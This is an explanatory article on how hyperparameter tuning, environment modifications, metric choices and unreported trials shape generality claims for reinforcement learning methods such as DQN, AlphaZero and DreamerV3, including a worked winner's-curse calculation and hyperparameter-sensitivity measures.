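# How much of an AI generality claim depends on unreported design choices and tuning

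## What a generality claim says, and the choices behind it

A generality claim is a statement that one AI system or learning method works across many different domains, such as fifty video games or a mix of games, robot control and navigation. Forecasters rely on such claims because a method that works in fifty domains seems likely to work in another. How likely depends partly on how the researchers picked the fifty domains, set the method's adjustable numbers, wrote the code, decided how long to train and chose to score the outcome. Much of the evidence on how far these decisions matter comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, so this section defines that field's terms first.

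### Agents, environments and scores

In reinforcement learning, one program, the agent, interacts with another, the environment. At each step the agent observes something about the environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rewards from one attempt at the task (an episode) add up to the return, and the agent learns by changing its behaviour to increase it. Researchers often discount rewards so that later ones count for less.

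*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running these experiments, starts with a small maze. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before it, and every extra step shrinks the value of that reward by 1%. Reaching the goal is therefore worth about 0.86 if it takes 15 steps and about 0.13 if it takes 200. The agent first stumbled on the goal after slightly fewer than 200 steps, and by the end of training it reliably took 15 to 17.

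That was one training run, in which one agent learned over a fixed number of steps. A second run would have gone differently, because a neural network starts from random weights and an agent's early luck shapes the experience it learns from afterwards. A number called the seed fixes these random events, and researchers use several seeds to see how much results vary by chance. When Patterson and colleagues ran 30 agents with the same algorithm in the same maze, the best agent performed far better than the worst. They judged that five runs are almost never enough to support a strong claim.

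Hyperparameters are settings that people choose, rather than values the agent learns in training. The standard example is the learning rate, which controls how much each new piece of experience changes the agent. Recent algorithms have dozens of hyperparameters. A baseline is an existing method that researchers run to compare with a new one. A benchmark is a standard task or set of tasks on which many groups report scores, such as the Atari suite of 57 old video games.

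A held-out test uses environments or test items that played no part in any design or tuning choice, and a held-out score is the performance on such a test. Most machine learning researchers routinely set data aside for this. In reinforcement learning, an agent commonly learns and is scored in the same environment, and Patterson and colleagues describe the usual split between training and test data as different or missing. A high benchmark score in reinforcement learning is therefore rarely a held-out score.

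### Three claims in the same words

"Our method masters fifty tasks" can mean at least three things.

A claim that an AI system can do fifty tasks may be a single-model claim, meaning that one trained model, with one set of learned weights, does all fifty. It may instead be a fixed-configuration claim, meaning that one algorithm with one set of hyperparameters learns each task from scratch, producing fifty separate agents, each good at one task. The claim for DreamerV3, a widely cited learning algorithm, is of this kind. A reconfigured-algorithm claim also involves fifty separate agents, but the researchers adjusted the algorithm's settings for each task before training.

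Patterson and colleagues offer an analogy that helps distinguish these claims. They compare an agent to an individual rat, an algorithm with fixed hyperparameters to a subspecies, and an algorithm with open hyperparameters to a species. A single-model claim is then about one rat that can run every maze. A fixed-configuration claim is about a subspecies whose members can each learn whichever maze they grow up in. A reconfigured-algorithm claim is about a species varied enough that a breeder can find a suitable subspecies for any given maze. Most of the interesting questions about this last kind of claim concern the breeder, who represents whoever sets the hyperparameters.

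The three kinds of claim support very different predictions about a new domain. Someone who believes a single-model claim might expect the existing model to show some competence there immediately. Even that goes beyond the claim if the model trained on all fifty of the tasks it performs, because such a result gives no direct evidence about tasks outside the training set. A fixed-configuration claim supports a more modest prediction. Somebody will have to build the new environment, supply a reward and do a full training run, but the published settings should work without further tuning.

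A reconfigured-algorithm claim implies only that good settings exist and that a competent team could find them. How much work that takes depends on the tuning budget (the number of settings tried, or the compute used to try them). This can be a real limitation. Patterson and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that controls cooling in a data centre, where trying even a handful of settings on the live system may be unrealistic. They also expect that Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a popular algorithm for continuous control, would probably do badly on a simple car-on-a-hill task with settings tuned for a simulated running robot. SAC may still be "general" in the reconfigured sense, but it is of little help to someone who gets only one attempt.

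### Choices that nobody experiences as cheating

Psychologists worked out the basic problem before machine learning researchers took it up. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the defensible choices researchers make during a study, such as when to stop collecting data, which observations to drop and which measures to compare. They reviewed how roughly 30 journal articles had handled implausibly fast reaction times. Some researchers excluded responses under 100 milliseconds, others used cutoffs of 150, 200 or 300, and others excluded the fastest 2.5%. A researcher can justify any of these rules because none of them is wrong.

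They then simulated experiments in which no effect existed, using a significance threshold that should produce a false positive 5% of the time. The simulated researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add participants after a disappointing first test, control for gender, and drop one of three conditions. Each option alone raised the false-positive rate to between 7.7% and 12.6%, and all four together raised it to 61%.

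"False-Positive Psychology" used an experiment with real participants to produce a statistically significant result that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" makes students almost a year and a half younger. The short report of the experiment was accurate, but it mentioned only 20 students, two songs and a correction for father's age. The full report added a third song, 14 more students, ten further measures and checks of the results after every ten or so participants. Without the correction for father's age, the effect was no longer significant.

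Simmons and colleagues argue that ambiguity about the right choice and a wish for a particular result are enough to cause this, without malice. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, go further and argue that the problem can arise even when a researcher tries only one analysis. They distinguish "fishing", which means running many tests and reporting the best, from a much more ordinary situation in which the researcher runs one sensible test but would have run a different one had the data come out differently. They write that the choices "do not feel like degrees of freedom" because each one seems forced given the data in hand.

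The same thing happens easily in AI research. Suppose a team tries a new algorithm on ten environments and it fails on one where the rewards are very large, so the team adds a step that rescales rewards. If it had failed in a maze with rare rewards instead, they would have added a bonus for exploring. Both changes are reasonable, and either way the team ends with one algorithm and one table of results, without having searched for a favorable result. But the team has used the ten environments to design the algorithm, so its score on them is no longer unbiased evidence of how it would perform on an eleventh.

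The parallel with psychology has limits. The finding that students grew younger was false outright, whereas an agent that plays forty games well does have that ability. In a generality claim, flexible choices usually inflate the size of an advantage or the range of domains a reader will expect it to cover. Gelman and Loken also say that multiplicity would not be a huge problem where real differences are large and measurements precise. For example, if a method solves a task on which every earlier method scored zero, a favorable choice of average does not explain the result.

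### Where the choices enter

The most visible choices are which environments researchers test on and which version of each they use. Mountain Car, in which an agent must drive a car up a hill, has been a standard test for decades. In early versions, an agent could wander for thousands of steps before it first reached the top. A popular software package later ended every attempt after 200 steps. Patterson and colleagues found that an algorithm using neural networks did much better, and more consistently, under short cutoffs like this. Success on Mountain Car can therefore refer to rather different tasks in different papers.

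The next choice is how to set the hyperparameters of the new method and its rivals. In one illustration, a supposedly new algorithm beats DQN, a well-known game-playing method, at landing a simulated spacecraft. But DQN was running on default settings from another task. Retuning it for the landing task improved it greatly and eliminated the new algorithm's apparent advantage.

Implementation covers everything in the code that the description of the algorithm omits or treats as a detail, such as how the program scales its inputs, what it does when an episode runs out of time, and how the agent behaves before it has learned anything.

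A team also chooses the training budget, how many seeds to run, and what to do about a run that collapses. Researchers test on Atari with both a short budget of 100,000 steps and the older one of 200 million, and algorithms rank very differently under the two.

The last choices are the metric and the way of combining results. One agent might spend 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode and then perform almost perfectly, while another finds the goal in 100 steps and improves slowly. The first looks like a much faster learner when results are plotted by episode, but the two may look level when results are plotted by step. Scores from different environments also come on different scales, so researchers must convert them before averaging, and the conversion determines how much each environment counts. The choice of metric also matters outside reinforcement learning. *Which Leakage Types Matter?*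 (Roth, 2026), a study of 2,047 tabular datasets, found that it changed the ranking of models on 31% of them.

These choices multiply, so even three defensible options at each of the five places give 243 possible studies of the same algorithm. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about tests of language models, which involve further choices.

### Unreported, in the appendix, or beside the claim

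Whether a reader can find out about a choice is a separate question from how much the result depends on it, and some choices go unreported. When Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce the original SAC results from the paper's description, their average over 30 runs was lower than the published figure. In the released code they found several things the paper did not mention, including an option to have the agent act at random for its first 10,000 steps. When they added this, their average closely matched the published one. A choice visible only in code counts as unreported, since almost nobody who cites a result reads the code.

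Other choices appear only in an appendix, so a careful specialist can allow for them but a forecaster working from the abstract cannot. Simmons and colleagues rejected posting materials and data as a solution for a similar reason: readers should not have to work through extra pages to learn that a condition had been dropped. An appendix may also be incomplete. For example, it may list the final hyperparameters without the number of settings that were tried and rejected.

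The third possibility is to state the choice with the claim. "One configuration, tuned on five Atari games and then run unchanged on the other 52" is barely longer than "one configuration across 57 Atari games", and from it a reader can tell which 52 scores to treat as evidence about new games. Tuning on five of the 57 was an early recommendation for the suite. Disclosing the choice lets a reader correct for it, although the result still depends on it just as much.

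### How much the best of several tries overstates

The more settings a team tries, the more its best score tends to overstate true performance. Suppose a team tries k equally good settings and reports the highest score. If each score is the true average plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the reported score will be too high by σ × m(k) on average, where m(k) is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, treats this as a case of the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to be the one who overestimated most.

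To find m(k), note that the top score lands at x when one of the k draws falls there and the other k − 1 fall below it. This gives

m(k) = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw falls below x. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, lists the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 5, 10 and 100 draws as 2.326, 3.078 and 5.015. By symmetry the highest sits half that gap above the mean, so m(k) is 1.16, 1.54 and 2.51.

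Take an algorithm whose true score is 60 at every setting, with a standard deviation of 4 points between single runs:

| Settings tried | Overstatement, in standard deviations | Expected report, one run per setting | Expected report, average of five runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 64.7 | 62.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 66.2 | 62.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 70.0 | 64.5 |

The algorithm is the same in every row. If a rival with a true score of 60 got one run at its default setting, a paper could show a ten-point lead that comes entirely from search. Averaging over more seeds reduces the noise and therefore the overstatement. The exact multipliers depend on the scores following a bell curve, but some overstatement occurs even without that assumption. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the best of two or more independent scores from the same distribution overstates the average whenever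 the scores vary.

Roth measured the effect in ordinary classification, not reinforcement learning, using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For random forests, which use randomness in training, reporting the best of 5, 10 or 100 seeds raised the AUC by 0.012, 0.016 and 0.026. The ratio of these gains is 1 : 1.33 : 2.17, close to the 1 : 1.32 : 2.16 that the formula predicts. Logistic regression, which gave the same answer for every seed, gained nothing. The absolute size of the gain is less certain than the ratio, since a separate experiment in the same study put the best-of-ten gain at 0.045, and this gain had nearly disappeared in datasets of 5,000 rows.

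Settings usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. According to Arbuzov, if a share λ of the variance in scores reflects true quality, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − λ), so it is halved when λ is three quarters. The overstatement also shrinks when the tries resemble one another, because ten near-copies of a setting count as fewer than ten independent tries.

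Researchers can guard against lucky seeds with fairly little extra work. They search for the best setting, run the winner again with new seeds and report only the new runs, which Patterson and colleagues consider a reasonable place to start. This doesn't correct for luck in how well the chosen variant suits the test domains, which matters most for generality. Suppose a hundred variants of an algorithm would do equally well on average over every domain anyone cares about. Their results on any particular ten domains will still differ, because each variant suits some tasks better than others. The variant that wins on those ten will keep winning there however many new seeds the team runs, and its advantage will disappear only when someone tests it on domains that weren't used to choose it.

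## What three well-known claims held fixed, and what they did not

DQN, AlphaZero and DreamerV3 are among the best-known results behind the idea that one learning method can work almost anywhere. All three support fixed-configuration claims or something close to them. The papers' methods sections and appendices show how much stayed the same, what the researchers built in, and which tasks they used to choose the settings.

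### DQN and its five tuning games

DQN learned to play Atari games from the screen image and the score. Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, a 2015 paper in *Nature*, and tested it on 49 games with one network design and one set of hyperparameters. The formula in Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a public presentation of the result, puts every game on one scale:

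100 × (DQN's score − random play) / (human score − random play)

Mnih and colleagues scaled the scores so that random button-pressing gets 0% and a professional games tester gets 100%. They counted anything above 75% as comparable to a human, and DQN passed that threshold on 29 of the 49 games.

They had picked the hyperparameters in an informal search on five games: Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider. They disclosed this in the paper and explained that a systematic search would have required too much computation. The other 44 games are therefore a held-out test of the hyperparameters. DQN passed the 75% mark on four of the five tuning games (80%) and on 25 of the other 44 (57%). With only five tuning games, that gap is weak evidence. It is more useful to compare the 57% on the held-out games with the 59% on all 49, which suggests that including the tuning games hardly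 inflated the headline result.

The way people prepared the game for the agent is harder to separate from the result. Software shrank each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and gave the network four recent frames at once, so it could tell which way a ball was moving. The agent chose an action only on every fourth frame and repeated it in between (frame skipping), which let it play roughly four times as many games with the same computation. During training, losing a life counted as the end of the game.

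Mnih and colleagues also clipped rewards, turning every positive reward into 1 and every negative one into −1. Point values vary widely between Atari games, and clipping lets one learning rate work for all of them. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that it also prevents the agent from distinguishing a 10-point target from a 200-point one.

The 2013 version of DQN used a shorter frame skip for Space Invaders than for other games, because the game's lasers blink and the usual skip made them invisible. By 2015 the software combined neighbouring frames, which kept blinking objects visible, so one frame-skip setting worked for every game. This is a good fix, and it became part of the same method used for all 49 games. But a hyperparameter table would not show that people found the problem by watching the method fail on a particular Atari game.

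The error bars in Google Research's presentation are also easy to misread. They give the spread over 30 evaluation episodes, so they show how much a trained agent's play varies from game to game, not how much retraining with a different seed would change the result.

### AlphaZero and the blank slate

AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go by playing against itself, without using human games. AlphaZero, which followed within months, used almost the same method for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In both, a neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations and produces better move probabilities. Training the network to match these probabilities and the game results makes the next round of search stronger.

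Silver and colleagues, who built AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, listed the knowledge they had supplied. The biggest item is the rules, as a perfect simulator that gives the search the legal moves, the position each leads to and the winner. They also designed the board encoding, which for chess is a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8, that record the pieces over the last eight positions and details such as castling rights. A separate encoding describes how pieces can move. AlphaGo Zero also exploited the fact that rotated or reflected Go positions are equivalent, but AlphaZero did not because chess and shogi lack this symmetry.

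Two training settings varied by game: the schedule for lowering the learning rate and the random noise that makes self-play try unusual moves. Silver and colleagues scaled the noise to the typical number of legal moves, using values of 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. Anyone could apply that rule to a fourth game without tuning, so it hardly weakens the generality claim.

The researchers tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings automatically on Go. AlphaZero used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, which makes chess and shogi close to a held-out test. It beat leading programs at both.

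In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the AlphaGo researchers' description of this line of work as "starting *tabula rasa*" (from a blank slate). He argues that the claims are overstated and that AI needs more attention to innateness, meaning the machinery a system has before it learns anything. Tree search is the clearest example, since people wrote it and much of the playing strength depends on it. If Marcus is right, AlphaZero partly shows that well-chosen built-in structure works, which is nearly the opposite of what "tabula rasa" suggests.

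The best reply is that AlphaZero's designers meant something narrower. The system was given no human games, opening book or piece values, and its tree search contains nothing specific to chess. A later DeepMind system, MuZero, planned with a model it had learned instead of the supplied simulator. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also learned Atari games. The simulator was therefore less essential than it had seemed in 2018, although MuZero kept the tree search.

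Marcus is right about the phrase. For a generality claim, though, the amount of built-in structure matters less than whether people had to change it between domains, and they changed very little between these three games. But chess, shogi and Go all have two players, exact rules, a fully visible board and a clear result, and a computer can easily simulate millions of games. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence about a fourth game of that sort but much weaker evidence about domains without those features, which is partly why forecasters have disputed what AlphaGo Zero implied about AI in general.

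### DreamerV3's single configuration

The claim for DreamerV3 is much broader. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) presented it as an algorithm that masters many domains "with fixed hyperparameters". According to the revised preprint's abstract, it outperforms specialized methods on over 150 tasks "with a single configuration". *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, the version published in *Nature* in 2025, kept the new phrase, replaced "domains" in the title with "control tasks", and added "to our knowledge" to the claim of a first in the video game Minecraft.

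The algorithm trains three neural networks. The world model predicts what will happen after each action. The actor learns to choose actions in short imagined sequences produced by the world model, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. All three learn from a memory of the agent's real experience, which the algorithm replays many times.

Algorithms like this used to need retuning whenever rewards changed in size or frequency, and much of DreamerV3's design deals with that problem. One device is a function that compresses large numbers:

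symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

A reward of 10 becomes 2.4 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.9, whereas DQN's clipping would turn both into 1. Another technique divides returns by an estimate of their recent spread, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, when that spread is large. It leaves small returns alone, since magnifying them would mostly magnify noise. This lets one exploration setting work for both tasks with constant rewards and tasks with rare rewards.

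Hafner and colleagues removed their robustness techniques one at a time on 14 tasks and found that each helped on average but mattered only on some tasks. A plausible reason why fixed settings could work here is that, with these techniques, the algorithm automatically makes some of the adjustments that people used to make by hand. Other researchers have since tried the techniques in a different algorithm.

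The revised preprint's hyperparameter table has 25 entries, including the learning rate, batch size and discount, and they are the same on every benchmark. A separate table of benchmarks shows what did change:

| Benchmark | Step budget | Replay ratio | Model size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 57 games | 200 million | 32 | 200 million |
| DMLab (3D mazes and puzzles), 30 tasks | 100 million | 32 | 200 million |
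| Minecraft, 1 task | 100 million | 32 | 200 million |
| ProcGen (games with randomized levels), 16 games | 50 million | 64 | 200 million |
| Visual control, 20 tasks | 1 million | 512 | 12 million |
| Control from joint readings, 18 tasks | 500,000 | 512 | 12 million |
| Atari with a short budget, 26 games | 400,000 | 128 | 200 million |
| BSuite (small diagnostic tests), 23 tasks | varies | 1,024 | 200 million |

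The replay ratio is the number of remembered steps the networks train on for each new step the agent takes. Each update uses 1,024 remembered steps, so a ratio of 1,024 means one update for every new step, and a ratio of 32 means one update for every 32 new steps. Benchmarks also differ in how many frames each action repeats for and how many environments run in parallel, mostly by convention or for speed.

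The rows cover 147 distinct tasks, just under 150. They add up to 191 because the 26 short-budget Atari games are also among the 57, and the 18 joint-reading tasks are also among the 20 visual ones. The tasks belong to only a handful of families, and the number of families is probably more relevant for predicting performance somewhere new.

### Do the two exceptions matter?

Hafner and colleagues give a reason for each exception. They chose the replay ratio to fit each benchmark's step budget, since an agent that takes fewer steps has to learn more from each one. They used the small model on the control tasks because they report that it performed as well as the large one and ran much faster.

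The second answer is convincing. If the 200-million-parameter model would have done equally well on control, using the smaller model saved computation but did not raise the score.

The first answer is mostly right, but short-budget Atari is an exception in the table. It has slightly fewer steps than the control tasks, yet its replay ratio is a quarter of theirs. In the first preprint, the same benchmark and budget had a ratio of 1,024 and a model with 18 million parameters. Between versions, the mean score on this benchmark rose from 112% to 125% of human level, while the median stayed at 49%. So the budget alone didn't determine the ratio, and somebody had to decide how to divide the computation between a bigger model and more updates.

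This is a less serious problem than it would be if the ratio had to be exactly right, which does not seem to be the case. When Hafner and colleagues ran tests on a DMLab task and on Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, performance rose as the ratio or the model size increased. A newcomer can therefore set both as high as the available hardware allows, which is much easier than finding a learning rate that is neither too high nor too low. Two environments are thin evidence for this rule, but as far as it holds, choosing the ratio depends more on available computing power than on hidden tuning.

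"Single configuration" is still imprecise here. According to the code's page on PyPI, an index of Python software, users should reproduce the results with the configuration for each task's benchmark. "One table of hyperparameters, with computation set per benchmark" would have been accurate.

### What fixed settings cost

An algorithm that uses the same settings for every task will sometimes fail where a small adjustment would have helped. On Freeway, an Atari game about getting a chicken across a road, DreamerV3 scored 0 on the short training budget. A rival, IRIS, scored 31 using a separate exploration setting for that one game. With 200 million frames, DreamerV3 scored 34, so its settings could work on Freeway but needed far more experience.

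A more worrying case is BSuite, where DreamerV3 had the best average, at 66% against 60% for the next best method, Bootstrapped DQN. In the exploration category, however, DreamerV3 scored 0.01 and Bootstrapped DQN scored 0.68. On Deep Sea, a test in which the agent must keep going in one direction to find a distant reward, DreamerV3 scored 0 and Bootstrapped DQN scored 1. A claim that a method works "across" a benchmark generally refers to the average, which can be high even if the method scores near zero on a whole type of problem.

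The comparisons with rivals are otherwise fairly demanding. Most rival scores come from published work by specialists who had designed or tuned their methods for that benchmark. The main exception is PPO, a standard algorithm that Hafner and colleagues ran themselves with one set of hyperparameters throughout. They tuned three of its settings and then checked it on ProcGen, where it was evidently competitive, scoring 42.8 against 41.2 for the original, highly tuned version.

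Specialized methods can also catch up with a general one. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, a 2025 paper, describes a method that scored 69.66% on Craftax-classic, a survival game, after a million steps. DreamerV3 scored 53.2% and humans 65.0%. The claim that DreamerV3 "outperforms specialized methods" was a comparison with the methods of its time. The newer result doesn't refute the claim that DreamerV3 works with fixed settings.

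### The domains that came after tuning

In an appendix to the first DreamerV3 preprint, Hafner and colleagues report that they tuned the hyperparameters on visual control and the 200-million-frame Atari benchmark together. They then trained on new domains, including Crafter, BSuite and Minecraft, "without further adjustment". The revised preprint omits this information, so its readers can't tell which benchmarks were held out from tuning.

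In the first preprint, DreamerV3 did well on all three. It scored 14.5% on Crafter, compared with 12.1% for the best previous method and 50.5% for human experts. On BSuite it averaged 0.63, compared with 0.54 for Muesli, a strong competing method. In Minecraft, 24 of 40 training runs found at least one diamond, which no earlier method had done from scratch without human data or a hand-designed curriculum. These results are the best evidence for the generality claim, better than more wins on Atari would be.

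The Atari result in that version, by contrast, depended on the choice of average. DreamerV3 beat its predecessor, DreamerV2, on the median score (302% of human level to 219%) but lost on the mean (920% to 1,149%). Hafner and colleagues quoted the medians in the text and put the means in an appendix. In the revision, DreamerV3 beat a stronger rival, MuZero, on both the median (830% to 693%) and the mean (3,381% to 3,054%).

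It disappeared because the algorithm had changed between the two preprints. Hafner and colleagues replaced the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), merged two learning rates into one, made the replay memory five times larger and changed how the critic learns, among other things. Both versions are called DreamerV3 and have fixed hyperparameters, but those hyperparameters differ between the versions.

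This particularly affects the Minecraft result. In the revised preprint, all ten runs found a diamond. If each run had still had a 60% chance, all ten would succeed only about 0.6% of the time, so the improvement is almost certainly real. But by then the researchers had seen how the first version did in Minecraft, and they had also doubled the replay ratio there. There is no record of whether the Minecraft results influenced any of the changes. The first version's 24 out of 40 is less impressive than ten out of ten, but a forecaster can learn more from it about how such an algorithm does in a domain its designers haven't tuned for.

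### What "out of the box" meant in Minecraft

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to collect wood, craft a series of tools, mine iron and dig deep underground. Hafner and colleagues say they ran DreamerV3 on this task with its default hyperparameters because training took too long for extensive tuning. The long training time alone doesn't rule out tuning, since 40 runs at 17 GPU-days each add up to 680 GPU-days, enough to try quite a few settings. A better reason to believe them is that DreamerV3 used the same settings for Minecraft as for the other benchmarks in the table, so any unreported tuning for Minecraft would also have had to work on Atari, robot control and the rest.

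The environment was another matter. Hafner and colleagues rebuilt it on top of MineRL, the software from an earlier Minecraft competition, and made several changes:

- The agent chose from a short list of 25 actions designed for the diamond task, including ready-made crafting actions.
- It received a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond, following the competition's scheme.
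- A jump key stayed down long enough to produce a jump, and the episode no longer ended before the agent could pick up its diamond.
- Blocks broke much faster, with the game's speed multiplier set to 100.

The last change, which makes blocks break faster, matters most. Breaking a block normally requires holding a key for up to hundreds of steps, and letting go resets the progress. An agent that picks each action partly at random will almost never hold the key long enough. Hafner and colleagues explained this problem in the first preprint and listed the faster block breaking as a limitation. In the revision, they say only that they followed the block-breaking setting of prior work, and they don't give its value.

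The milestones also help, because they mark the route to the diamond. But PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow had the same milestones and the same fast blocks, and Hafner and colleagues had tuned settings for all three. These algorithms averaged between 5.1 and 7.1 points per episode, compared with 9.1 for DreamerV3, and none found a diamond. The changes to the environment therefore don't explain DreamerV3's advantage over the other three. They do weaken the inference that DreamerV3 would learn if someone connected it to the ordinary game, or to any similarly awkward environment.

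Every agent in the revised preprint found a diamond at some point in 100 million steps, but at the end of training only 0.4% of episodes produced one, or about one in 250. In the first version, 40 runs of 100 million steps each produced 50 diamond episodes in total. Since an episode lasts at most 36,000 steps, the runs included at least 111,000 episodes, and the success rate over all of training was below one in 2,200. Hafner and colleagues say this leaves a challenge for future research.

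News coverage made DreamerV3 sound faster than it was. Scientific American (2025) reported that it needs around nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, against 20 to 30 minutes for an expert. But nine days is roughly the computing time for a full training run, and according to the project page, the first diamond came after 17 days of play. In the same article, Keyon Vafa, a computer scientist at Harvard, described the work more precisely as "training a single algorithm to perform well across diverse reinforcement-learning tasks" and called the results fantastic.

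### The three claims side by side

| | DQN | AlphaZero | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant across domains | Network design, hyperparameters, preprocessing | Learning method, main network design, search settings | 25 listed hyperparameters |
| Varied by domain | Number of available actions | Exploration noise, learning-rate schedule, board and move encodings | Replay ratio, model size, action repeat, parallel environments |
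| Supplied by people | Clipped rewards, frame skipping, a signal for lost lives | Rules as a perfect simulator, tree search | In Minecraft, a short action list, milestone rewards and fast block breaking |
| Where people chose the settings | Five of the 49 games | Go, for the search settings | Atari and visual control, for the first version |
| Where they disclosed it | Methods section | Main text and methods | Methods and appendices, with some details only in the first preprint |

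None of these researchers hid a setting that would overturn the result. The differences that should lower confidence in the generality claims are mostly in the environment. AlphaZero had a simulator, and DreamerV3 had blocks that broke faster and a tailored action list. People who apply a method in a new domain have to do this kind of work themselves, and a hyperparameter table doesn't show how much of it there will be.

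### The trials that no paper records

Close reading can establish the final configuration, but not how many others the researchers tried first. Mnih and colleagues called their search informal and gave no count. Hafner and colleagues said more about ideas that failed. In the first preprint, they compare 12 alternatives to parts of their algorithm and mention others that brought no benefit, such as a more elaborate way of restraining the actor. They don't say how many hyperparameter settings they tried either. Without such a number, nobody can work out how much reporting the best of several tries overstates the result.

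Later papers occasionally show how much tuning went unreported. In *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018), Chen and colleagues at DeepMind disclosed that they had repeatedly tuned AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, during its development. One round of tuning before the 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol raised its win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 66.5%.

A research programme also accumulates trials from one paper to the next. The first Dreamer handled only continuous control, and DreamerV2 surpassed human performance on Atari. When Hafner and colleagues tuned DreamerV3 on control and Atari together, they started from a design that had already succeeded on both. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) reports that Dreamer 4, which has a new objective and architecture, can obtain Minecraft diamonds after learning only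 from recorded data. Each new version draws on lessons from the benchmarks used to develop earlier ones, and a count of the trials behind a single paper would leave out that earlier work.

The unreported number of settings tried matters much less for Crafter, BSuite and Minecraft in the first DreamerV3 preprint. Hafner and colleagues couldn't have fitted the algorithm to domains they hadn't yet run, however many settings they tried on Atari and visual control. Readers still have to trust that "without further adjustment" was literally true, and that the paper didn't omit other new domains where the algorithm did badly.

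## Tuning sweeps: how much of a score comes from adjusting settings to each environment

A careful reader can learn from a methods section which hyperparameters a team ended up with, but measuring how much those choices contributed to the score requires a sweep, in which researchers train the same algorithm with many different settings and compare the results. A setting here means a full set of hyperparameter values, such as one learning rate together with one exploration bonus. Papers that introduce a new algorithm rarely include a large sweep, because every setting needs its own training runs in every environment. But in the past few years several groups have run sweeps as studies in their own right, at least four of them with more than 100,000 training runs each.

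### One algorithm, three scores

Suppose an algorithm averages 0.85 out of 1 across a set of environments. Whether we should expect a similar score in other environments depends on how the researchers chose its settings.

If they picked the best setting separately for each environment, 0.85 is a per-environment tuned score, which is the number behind a reconfigured-algorithm claim. If they had to use one setting throughout and picked whichever did best overall, it is a cross-environment tuned score. A fixed-configuration claim can't honestly report anything higher than that. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define an algorithm's hyperparameter sensitivity as the gap between the two:

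Φ(ω) = (1/|E|) Σₑ maxₕ Γ(ω, e, h) − maxₕ (1/|E|) Σₑ Γ(ω, e, h)

Here ω is the algorithm, |E| is the number of environments, and Γ(ω, e, h) is the algorithm's score in environment e with setting h. Both halves use the same scores, but the left half takes the best score in each environment and then averages them, while the right half averages each setting's scores over all the environments and then takes the best average.

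Take an algorithm with three possible settings and two environments:

| Setting | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

A team that tunes for each environment will use setting A in the first and B in the second, and report (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. A team that uses one setting for both will choose C and report 0.70. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.15, so 18% of the 0.85 score came from adjusting the settings to each environment.

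C's score still benefits from tuning, because the team chose C for doing well in these two environments. Someone with a new environment needs the held-out score, which neither half of the formula gives, but the table allows a rough estimate. If the team tunes only on Environment 1, it picks A, which scores 0.3 in Environment 2. If it tunes only on Environment 2, it picks B, which scores 0.4 in Environment 1. The average held-out score is 0.35, half the cross-environment tuned score. Tuning on a single environment is an extreme case, and the drop should shrink as a team tunes on more environments and more varied ones. But the formula doesn't limit the drop, and even an algorithm with zero sensitivity on the environments in a study could do badly with the same setting somewhere else.

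Real scores come on very different scales. In the results that Adkins and colleagues tabulate, PPO (the standard algorithm that Hafner and colleagues used as a baseline for DreamerV3) earns an average return of about 2,312 on Halfcheetah, a simulated running robot, and about 33 on Swimmer, a simulated swimming one. Adkins and colleagues therefore pool all the results in an environment, from every algorithm and setting in the study, and rescale them:

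Γ = (p − p₅) / (p₉₅ − p₅)

where p is the average return over the whole of training, and p₅ and p₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the pool. A score of 0.9 therefore means "close to the best that anything in this study achieved" and may be far from the best possible.

### Techniques that raised the score and the need for tuning

Adkins and colleagues applied their measure to plain PPO and six variants, each of which adds one technique for rescaling a quantity inside the algorithm, such as its observations. They varied four hyperparameters: the learning rates of PPO's two neural networks, the strength of a bonus for trying varied actions, and λ, which controls how much the algorithm relies on observed rewards rather than its own predictions. Five values of each give 625 settings. They ran each algorithm 200 times at every setting in each of five simulated robot environments from the physics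 package Brax, for a total of over 4.3 million training runs.

None of the six PPO variants both raised the per-environment tuned score and lowered sensitivity compared with plain PPO. People often recommend such techniques because they should make tuning easier, which would mean lower sensitivity.

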